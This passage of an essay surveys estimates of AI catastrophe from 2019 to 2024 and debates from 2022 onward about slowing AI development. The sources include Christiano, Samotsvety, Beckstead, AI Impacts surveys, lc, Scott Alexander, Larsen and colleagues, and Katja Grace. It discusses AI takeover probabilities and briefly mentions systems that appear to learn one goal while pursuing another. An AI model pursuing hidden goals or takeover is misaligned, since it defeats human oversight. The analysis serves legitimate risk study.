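In the same interview he explained why the number wasn't higher. He gave odds of about two to one that a real alignment problem existed. If it did, people might cope with it as it came up, find a theoretical solution in advance, or decline to build the dangerous systems. Even an unaligned AI might be "probably not that bad". The 10% and the two-to-one odds together imply that he expected to lose about 15% of the future's value if the problem was real. He warned that these possibilities were not independent, because a civilisation too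 incompetent to solve the problem would also be worse at agreeing not to build the systems.

In April 2023 he gave separate estimates for several events. By "powerful AI" he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI that people build takes over | 15% |
| That AI doesn't take over, but AI that it builds later does | 7% |
| Any AI takeover | 22% |
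| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, another 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for everything else, including permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. The 10% from 2019 left out over half of what the 46% includes, and it measured lost value instead of probability, so the two figures don't show that his estimate more than quadrupled.

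His 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that people build is closer to what he was estimating in 2019. If such a takeover destroyed two thirds of the future's value (a share chosen for illustration), the expected loss would be 15% × 2/3, or 10%, the same figure he gave in 2019. If it destroyed nearly everything, the loss would be nearly 15%, in the middle of his range from December 2021. Including the later takeovers would give between about 15% and 22%. He may have become somewhat more worried, but his figures don't establish it.

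His estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a small change. In 2019 he said he had made up the 10%, that he would give different numbers if asked again, and that his views varied more from day to day than they really changed. In 2023 he said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. By his account, his answers could differ more within a week than his 2019 and 2021 figures did.

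Christiano's estimate depends even more on his assumptions about other people's behaviour. The 15% assumes realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. Without any such effort, he said, it would be about 50%, and if nobody ever made an effort, an eventual takeover would be perhaps 80% to 90% likely. One reader who put the overall danger at 80% to 90% had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that their estimates were so close.

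Published lists usually omit which outcome each person was estimating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano 46% and Yudkowsky over 95%, and warns that people define "doom" differently, but doesn't say which definition each person used. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists Christiano's estimate for extinction as 20%, but that figure was for the death of more than half of humanity. Anyone who compared the two lists would think Christiano had given two very different estimates of the same risk.

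He does seem more worried about the near future now. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He gave no figure, and he said this after four more years of AI progress, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2022.

### Forecasters and funders in September 2022

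Two sets of estimates came out within two weeks of each other in September 2022. Samotsvety, the forecasting group that Steinhardt had paid for a separate forecast, published one set, from eleven forecasters, on 9 September. It did so partly because the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had asked for the estimates.

On 23 September, the foundation's Future Fund announced prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, supplied the probability estimates that entrants had to shift. According to a footnote, these were his personal odds and didn't necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team.

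| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, all eleven | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| Samotsvety, five newer to effective altruism | The same | 14% |
| Samotsvety, all eleven | Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% |
| Samotsvety, five newer to effective altruism | The same | 23% |
| Beckstead | Extinction or a drastic loss of potential through loss of control of AGI, if it arrives by 2070 | 15% |

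Samotsvety's forecasts for takeover by 2100 ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gives small probabilities more influence than an ordinary average does. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. Samotsvety's combined estimate of 25% would probably have been higher with an ordinary average, so it isn't directly comparable with the means of other surveys.

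Beckstead offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved his 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Samotsvety's estimate of 38% was already above the 35% threshold, though its question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse. FTX, the exchange behind the fund, collapsed that autumn, and Beckstead later wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any of the prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor contest with $225,000 in prizes.

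Neither Samotsvety nor Beckstead gave an earlier answer to the same question, so their figures don't show a rise. The figures show only that serious forecasters and a major funder held double-digit estimates by late 2022.

### Machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers similar questions in four surveys, all led by Katja Grace, so the results can show whether a much larger group changed its mind. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, August 2022) reported that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, the same as in 2016.

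The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority did rise between those two surveys, from 49% to 69%. But a person can want more safety research without thinking catastrophe more likely, perhaps because the subject now seems more respectable or the research more practical.

The answers behind the unchanged median also varied widely. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the bad outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%. Since most people answer in round numbers, a few more answers of 10% would have raised the median from 5% to 10%.

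The same survey shows this instability in two questions that Grace had added, which mentioned extinction explicitly and went to different people. One covered human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI in any way, and its median answer was 5%. The other covered only cases where this resulted from people's inability to control AI, yet its median was 10%. Grace suggested that the result might be due to chance, because the middle of the answers lay so close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

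The later surveys repeated the broader question about the chance of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in October 2023, when respondents had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was still 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Their forecast of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2059 to 2047 in a single year. Many of them apparently came to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more likely to end badly.

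The median finally doubled in the fourth survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on results that appeared in September 2026, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for answers collected in December 2024. The mean had risen by only about two percentage points. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 48% in 2022 for an "extremely bad" outcome. The wording isn't identical, but the two percentages suggest that a small shift in opinion could have doubled the median.

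Researchers still disagreed widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave estimates of 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The survey's organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and used answers from 1,580 people. They thought the sample probably contained too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the organisers used to find participants.

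The typical machine-learning researcher did not become more pessimistic in 2021 and 2022, whatever happened among safety specialists. The median estimate first rose more than two years after the last of MIRI's announcements and Carlsmith's revision.

### Whether the worried publish more

People who become more worried have an obvious reason to say so, while people whose estimates haven't changed have little to announce. As an invented example, suppose that 20 researchers become more worried and 20 become less worried, all by the same amount. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second write about it, readers will see ten rises and two falls, although the average hasn't changed. Nobody has counted the researchers who revised their estimates in private, so this effect can't be measured for 2021 and 2022.

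There is better evidence that estimates depend on who is surveyed. Audience members surveyed before a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate near 50% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with the machine-learning researchers' median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, but also mentions changes in the wording of the question and more than two years of AI progress.

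Samotsvety offers a closer comparison because everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. The five forecasters who hadn't been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining gave a 14% chance of takeover by 2100, compared with 25% for the whole group. They were slightly more confident that transformative AI would arrive by then, at 86% instead of 81%. If only transformative AI could take over, dividing the first estimate by the second gives the chance of takeover if such AI arrives by 2100, which is roughly 16% for the five and 31% for the whole group. The five therefore gave a lower chance of takeover because they thought such AI was less dangerous. But five people is a very small sample, and several of them had become more involved in effective altruism since joining.

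Forecasters with good records also gave very different estimates. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Samotsvety, which also included some superforecasters, put the chance of AI takeover alone at 25%. A takeover needn't kill everyone, which explains part of the gap. The rest probably depends on which forecasters took part and how much they had read about AI.

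Before 2021, caution may have biased published estimates downward. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger complained about a 2017 estimate from 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a hundred years at 1% to 10%. He believed that most specialists privately thought the risk was higher, and he worried that readers remember only the lowest number in a range. If people only became franker, published estimates would rise without any change in beliefs.

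MIRI became franker, and Yudkowsky said he had spent years trying not to alarm people. Bensinger's claim about the rest of the field is less certain, because his May 2021 survey found a much smaller majority above 10% than he had predicted. But one commenter noticed that the survey's results ranked about fourth highest among roughly 15 published estimates. If only the most worried people had been publishing, a survey of their colleagues should have been lower than most of those estimates. The result suggests that caution had kept some high estimates private, unless worried people were more likely to answer the survey.

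Greater frankness is easier to tell apart from a changed estimate when looking at individuals. It may explain much of the change in Yudkowsky's public statements, but it doesn't explain the rise in Carlsmith's estimate, because he had published a definite figure and then publicly replaced it with a higher one for the same event.

### Whether people followed one another

If several researchers raise their estimates because they trust the same person, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Statisticians can express this as the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If *n* people's errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the number is:

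n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eleven people's opinions with a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.5 independent opinions, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as fewer than two. Nobody knows the correlation among AI safety researchers, but there is direct evidence that it isn't zero.

Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read Carlsmith's report or watched his presentation of it, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism". Instead, almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, and he wrote that their estimates had changed his own view somewhat. He didn't give his earlier figure, so this can't count as a documented rise in his estimate.

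Lifland also ranked the sources he would defer to. His first choice was individuals with good judgement who had spent a lot of time on AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith. His second was Samotsvety's combined forecasts, and his third was those of superforecasters. He gave little weight to surveys of AI experts because he thought many respondents had never considered it their job to think carefully about very powerful AI. His reasons are sensible, but anyone who follows this ranking will hear mostly from people who know one another's work.

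Beckstead relied on Carlsmith too. He called Carlsmith's probabilities for the separate steps "pretty reasonable", thought the total was perhaps somewhat low, and said he would probably change his own figure if someone persuaded him that those probabilities should be very different. His 15% and Carlsmith's estimate therefore shouldn't count as two independent estimates. Cotra had also described social pressure on her timelines.

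However, these people didn't simply copy one another's numbers. After reading the same report, Samotsvety's members still disagreed by a factor of thirty about the chance of takeover. The FTX Foundation had asked for their forecasts, yet Beckstead's figure two weeks later was less than half of theirs, even if the broader wording of Samotsvety's question explains some of the gap. Christiano had argued with MIRI for years and knew in 2019 that his estimate was lower than anyone's there, but by April 2023 he hadn't moved far towards them.

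It is harder to tell whether Carlsmith was following others, because he mostly discussed the subject with people who were already worried. But he had apparently changed his mind before Yudkowsky published either "Death with Dignity" or *AGI Ruin*, so those posts were probably not the cause.

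## Proposals in 2022 to slow AI development

Someone who thinks alignment researchers will run out of time can help them work faster or try to get them more time. Nearly all the plans that Soares reviewed in July 2022 aimed to improve the research. Between April and December 2022, a few writers asked why so few people in the field were trying to slow AI development. Their readers argued over whether anyone could slow it and whether trying would make things worse.

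### Why few people had tried

In item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave the best-known reason for not trying to slow AI development. He wrote that people can't decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the strongest developers all held back, weaker ones would catch up, so restraint would only postpone the deadline. He allowed one exception, a worldwide halt to all progress in both hardware and software.

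If developers decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead grows quickly with the number of developers. But a law, or a danger that everyone recognises, could make most of them stop for the same reason, and the people who wanted to slow AI were mostly hoping for something like that.

Christiano also expected coordination to be difficult, but he gave strict limits on computing a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave human survival. Both estimates can be right only if the limits would fail to prevent a catastrophe, because effective limits would be one way to survive.

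Safety researchers also had reasons to keep quiet. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field's founders thought a small group of very clever people could solve the problem, and feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. This fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger to a wide audience, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

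Others feared losing influence with the companies. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought any attempt at regulation would persuade AI researchers that safety people were their enemies. He also expected it to fail, because nearly everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases.

Another worry about a pause, often called "overhang", is that AI abilities might jump when it ended. Matuschak notes in *Slow down AI* that this could happen because algorithms and hardware would keep improving during a ban on large training runs. For example, if the computing power a developer could afford doubled every year, the first developer to train a large model after a five-year ban could use 32 times as much as before. Without the ban, people would have seen the intermediate systems. This objection matters most to people who, like Christiano, rely on those systems to reveal problems early.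 It applies less to a limit that governments relax gradually.

### Persuading researchers to stop

In April 2022, lc compared AGI to Iran's nuclear programme as Israel sees it. Israel builds missile defences, but it also tries to delay the programme through sanctions, sabotage and persuading scientists to leave. Its strategists value a year's delay even though Iran might get the bomb eventually. lc thought people who expected AGI to kill everyone, and who had little hope for alignment, should value delay in the same way. However, lc had found the subject of slowing AI development close to taboo.

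lc chose only persuasion from this list of methods. They wanted someone to set up an organisation that would talk to researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, measure which arguments worked, and help those who quit find other careers. The aim was to slow research leading to AGI for as long as possible, and lc counted every hour of delay as another hour of life for billions of people.

lc had already tried this on EleutherAI, a collective that built large language models and released them to the public. Many of its members accepted that AGI was dangerous. lc went into their chat room and argued politely for about an hour, and some members admitted that publishing one of their technical advances had been a mistake. The group soon began using its models for alignment research, though it had mentioned such plans before lc arrived. lc didn't know whether the conversation had made a lasting difference.

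Several readers doubted that this would work elsewhere. One pointed out that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI didn't share EleutherAI's worries. Another warned that a researcher who feels accused will be harder to persuade next time, even with better arguments.

The campaign might also remove the wrong people. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of them worried about AI, and half of the worried ones leave. It loses a tenth of its researchers, and the share who are worried falls from 20% to about 11%. lc didn't want to drive out anyone working on alignment, but doubted that worried people whose work advanced AI were restraining their colleagues much.

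Another reader thought the comparison with Iran failed because Iran has a limited supply of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI companies can retrain people from neighbouring fields. lc replied that only a few organisations were making the advances that mattered, but accepted that delay would stop working once everybody knew how to build AGI for between $1 billion and $10 billion.

One commenter had argued for years against calling for bans. He had compared the situation in AI to a world where the only recognised experts on the long-term effects of fossil fuels were oil engineers and executives. He thought it was better in such a world to win the engineers over than to attack their industry. He changed his mind partly because he had moved his median estimate for the arrival of AGI from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time to persuade people. He still wanted a well-coordinated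 group to plan any campaign, rather than individuals acting alone.

### Regulation and the fear of helping the wrong developer

A LessWrong post that July, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, opened with its author's distress at seeing the time before AGI shrink. A year later, the author thought the post had been emotional and not very careful, and preferred a more specific policy. Developers would have to show that new systems were reasonably interpretable and passed a set of safety tests. If enough people became convinced of the danger, there would be a hard cap on the computing power used in any training run, lowered over time to offset better algorithms.

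Such a cap would have to fall quickly, which illustrates Yudkowsky's point about algorithms. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, the rate in the later review of Cotra's forecast, a developer needs only a third as much computing as the year before to get the same result. To keep abilities level, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After five years it would be 1/243 of its original level, and many more people would own enough hardware to exceed it.

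Scott Alexander examined the idea from the other side in his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, also called *Why Not Slow AI Progress*. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's 2022 episode of the same name dates the essay to 8 August. He compared AI to an imagined world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to one friendly community and went to the same parties. Founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had talked about the danger of AI from the beginning, and former OpenAI safety researchers had started Anthropic.

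Alexander feared that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly slow those that cared about being shamed. Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might give researchers time to transform alignment.

The choice also depends on how likely each developer is to succeed at alignment. If OpenAI had a 50% chance in 2040 and Facebook a 20% chance in 2044, the delay would not be worth the added risk. If no developer had more than a 1% chance at either date, OpenAI's greater care would matter much less than four more years of life. Alexander's objection is therefore much stronger for people who think catastrophe is moderately likely than for people who share Yudkowsky's estimate.

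He considered several ways to slow everyone at once:

- Campaigners worried about surveillance, unfair algorithms or jobs could join people worried about extinction and press for general limits on research.
- Governments could let three large companies work on AGI, slowly and carefully, and shut out their smaller competitors.
- Privacy rules could restrict the data that developers use for training.
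- Standards bodies could write safety rules that other countries might later adopt.

Alexander disliked several of these proposals as "a sort-of-libertarian" but would have accepted them if they worked. He worried most that American rules would not bind China, whose government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security. He told people in AI policy that an agreement with China sounded very hard. They asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded that it wasn't.

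He still thought the case for turning against the companies was weak. They paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and some companies were considering a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had spoken of pausing when superintelligence was close. A hostile campaign might lose all this and alienate the students and academics needed for alignment research.

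Persuading doubters could also take too long. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader said they would change their mind if an AI became as good at long, uncertain real-world tasks as AlphaGo was at Go. Another replied that alignment researchers would consider it too late by then.

### Buying time

On 5 November, Akash Wasil posted a more organised plan, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), written with Thomas Larsen and Olivia Jimenez. All three had previously encouraged almost every technically minded person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought that 40–60% of alignment researchers should try to delay AGI instead, compared with the roughly 20% they believed were already doing so.

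Larsen and colleagues wanted these people to work mostly with the companies. Researchers could turn abstract warnings into experiments, such as one in which a system appears to learn one goal but actually learns another, and discuss the results with laboratory staff. They could bring competing companies together at conferences and encourage agreements on publication. They could also build tests for dangerous behaviour, as Beth Barnes's evaluations project was trying to do, so that a company with a bad result would hold back its model and warn the others. In the best case, Larsen and colleagues thought, such tests might delay AGI by several years.

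Publishing less would slow competitors a little at a time. Google had reported that one change to PaLM's design made it about 15% faster to train. Larsen and colleagues cited this as an insight that other companies could not have copied if Google had kept it secret.

They also argued that a year of delay just before AGI is worth more than a year of delay today. By then there would be more alignment researchers, who would understand the problem better and know what kind of system they had to align. They thought AI assistants might make a year of research at that point worth five to ten present years. They also believed that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher could do more good by giving the best ones more time than by working on alignment directly.

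They roughly calculated that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of alignment research. A commenter, Linch, offered a simple calculation with a far worse result. He guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI. If one person's effort could offset one person's contribution to AI progress, a year of it would delay AGI by 1/30,000 of a year. The 300 alignment researchers would together gain 300/30,000, or 0.01, of a researcher-year. To break even, someone would therefore have to be 100 times better at buying time than at research.

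The estimates differ by a factor of at least 150, mostly because they assume different amounts of influence per person. Linch's calculation treats each person as one among 30,000. Larsen and colleagues hoped that a convincing test or a good argument would reach a few executives and change what hundreds of researchers did. They gave no example of a company that had slowed down for such a reason, so the higher estimate depends on work that nobody had yet tried on a large scale.

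Larsen thought the best objection was that if the careful companies slowed down, a less careful one might win. Larsen's best guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead, which would give them some room to slow down. Larsen was also willing to accept a lower chance that the winner would use good safety methods in return for a better chance that such methods would exist.

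#### The risks of becoming a campaign

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought the world would become much worse if many people followed this advice, even though he considered buying time one of the best uses of his own life. He feared that a community organised around political aims would start to exaggerate, and that young people would learn to persuade others before they had thought the subject through. He also expected that some people who heard about a very powerful technology would want to build it. He noted that environmentalists had been the main opponents of nuclear power, contrary to their own goals.

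Habryka was no more hopeful about raising general concern for safety. He predicted that people would fight over who controlled the AI, though he thought the greater danger was that nobody would control it. He added that laws requiring AI to be transparent might even make it less transparent if lawmakers didn't understand the problem. Another commenter answered that companies could adopt useful habits from industries that manage serious hazards, such as looking for unseen failures and distrusting simple explanations of accidents. Habryka replied that "the real safety culture is just 'sanity'", and that leaders who can't follow a long argument won't gain much from other safety habits.

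One reader asked why people shouldn't give up a little integrity to win political power when the whole world was at stake. Habryka answered that others notice bad reasoning and stop trusting the people who use it, and that someone who has become slightly less honest also cares slightly less about staying honest. He added that in a slow takeoff the world would become at least as confusing as it had been during COVID, and clear judgement would be scarce. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against lying in "Death with Dignity".

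These are good reasons to be careful about who campaigns and how, but weaker reasons not to build tests or write papers, which made up much of what Larsen and colleagues proposed.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace gave the fullest defence of the idea on 22 December, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained of a double standard in her field, where people had spent about fifteen years trying to design a superintelligence that would take over the world and make it good, but called it unrealistic to coordinate a large number of people. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was right, and thought people should at least study it as seriously as they had studied alignment.

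Her definition of slowing down included less AI progress overall, a shift from risky research to safer research, and a halt to certain kinds of system until people were confident they were safe, which for some systems might never happen. Almost anyone could help, including scientists, funders, chip makers, legislators and members of the public. Researchers could agree in advance on when to pause, governments could restrict the supply of computing power, and journals could certify a result without publishing the details. In the 1940s, physicists around Leo Szilard had kept nuclear research from Germany in a similar way, by having journals record papers but delay printing them.

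#### Technologies that people held back

Grace disputed the common assumption that someone will build any technology that is possible and useful. She said that people leave most possible machines unbuilt, usually because they are worthless. If a kind of AI would probably kill its owner, she argued, it would be worthless too, and someone would build it only by mistake.

People have slowed or stopped other valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, paused their own experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on rules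 at a conference in Asilomar, California.

Grace's most useful examples for AI are human cloning and the genetic modification of babies. Either might give a country an advantage, but countries with very different cultures have barely pursued them, even though Grace knew of no formal agreement against doing so. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

She also thought economic pressure was weaker than people supposed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

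Her list refutes the claim that slowing a valuable technology would be extreme or unheard of, but it is weaker evidence that AGI could be slowed. A country that genetically modified its babies would wait decades for any benefit, while an AI company can sell a better model within months. Nuclear weapons seemed to offer an advantage more like AGI's, and several countries built them. Partial restrictions can also leave a technology in wide use, as they have with nuclear power. Restrictions like that would not prevent catastrophe if, as Yudkowsky thought, a single reckless developer would be enough to cause it.

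#### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace used a series of simple games to answer the fear of losing a race to China or Facebook. In an ordinary arms race, each of two players decides whether to build weapons, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both build and each ends up one unit poorer.

She then changed the rules so that if either player builds, both lose everything, ten units each. Under these rules, neither should build, even if the other does, because building only adds a cost. Someone who is sure that unaligned AI means death therefore has no reason to race.

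Most people are less certain than that, so she combined the two games by supposing that building brings catastrophe with a probability of 50%. Her game also works for any other probability, *p*. A player who builds alone can expect:

10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 1 = 9 − 20p

This is positive only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, staying out costs ten units in any case, either to the catastrophe or to the winner. Joining in costs 1 + 10p, which is less than ten if *p* is below 90%. The best choices are therefore:

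| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | If the other player holds back | If the other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Only the top row is an arms race. In the middle row, each player wants to do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both stop without giving up any advantage.

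Grace warned that the numbers were invented, and that human extinction would be a loss far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from catastrophe were 100 units instead of ten, the lower limit would fall from 45% to about 8%, while the upper limit would stay at 90%. Beckstead's 15% and Samotsvety's 38%, both estimates of the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, would then lie in the middle row.

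But the players also have to agree on how great the danger is. If one player puts the risk at 2%, that player will build regardless, and the other should then build too unless its own estimate is above 90%. Two careful governments could end up racing because one of them disbelieved the warnings. The spread of published estimates, from under 1% to nearly 100%, is therefore an obstacle to any agreement.

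In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent put no effort into safety and had a 5% chance of mishandling an aligned AI. Half of the careful side's safety work also helped the opponent. The careful side did best in this example by working only on safety and letting the opponent win, even though the assumptions seem to favor racing.

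By a rough calculation, if both sides race, the chance of one of the two bad outcomes is 14%, whoever wins. If the careful side's safety research gets the opponent halfway to full safety and halves that chance to 7%, the opponent's possible mistakes bring the total to at most 12%. This result depends on the opponent using the research, and Grace acknowledged that nobody can be sure it would. She claimed only that people shouldn't assume racing is best without doing the calculation.

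#### Friends, regulators and the value of a few years

Grace rejected the idea that asking for slower progress would betray friends at AI companies, since many of them thought AI was dangerous and presumably didn't want to destroy the world. If they might retaliate, she wrote, people should call that a risk of punishment, not a breach of cooperation. She also noted that people outside the safety community, or outside the United States, could act. If only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China was well placed to propose that both countries slow down together.

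She didn't think ordinary people were hard to persuade, either. She couldn't remember having trouble discussing the danger with strangers, and some of them, including a makeup artist and a driver in Santiago, were worried too. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would produce a considerable slowdown, though she admitted having little evidence. She also didn't think regulators needed to understand AI well, since badly designed rules slow industries all the time.

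Even a year's delay seemed valuable to her. It would give the world eight billion more person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020, and one year might be enough to secure several more years of delay.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a good objection to Grace's claim about clumsy regulation. Public pressure might lead to limits that apply to companies with AGI safety teams but not to companies that say they are only building powerful tools. Such rules would slow AI on average while helping the developers who worry least about safety. Grace's argument works best for limits that apply whatever a company calls its product, such as limits on chips or computing power.

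A later reviewer of Grace's essay called it one of the most important posts of 2022, but shared Habryka's fear that a campaign would damage people's judgement. The reviewer thought a campaign could easily gain ground by allying with people who had other complaints about AI, but that it would be hard to do this without starting to blur the two groups' beliefs. Grace left open whether faster progress now might be safer because it could reduce later jumps, and thought most arguments of this kind could go either way.

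### From 2022 to 2026

Calls to slow AI reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on the largest training runs. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that a pause wasn't enough and that governments should shut down such work everywhere. A LessWrong reviewer later credited him with making the subject acceptable to discuss, but noted that lc had raised it first.

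By 2024, MIRI had shifted its main focus from technical research to policy and public communication, hoping for a long international halt. This was consistent with item 4, to which Yudkowsky had allowed one exception, a worldwide halt. He had changed his mind about where to put the effort. MIRI had so little hope for alignment that even an unlikely agreement looked like the better chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research*, on the book's website, they oppose building more advanced AI in order to learn how to align it. They see no reason in principle why people with enough understanding and different tools couldn't align a superintelligence, but they consider current methods a dead end. With this argument they directly answer the hope, common in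 2022, that the most useful time to pause would be shortly before AGI.

AI companies had also begun to slow parts of their own work by 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. The Associated Press reported another pause in late September. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. The other two depend on competitors and governments, as most of the 2022 proposals did.
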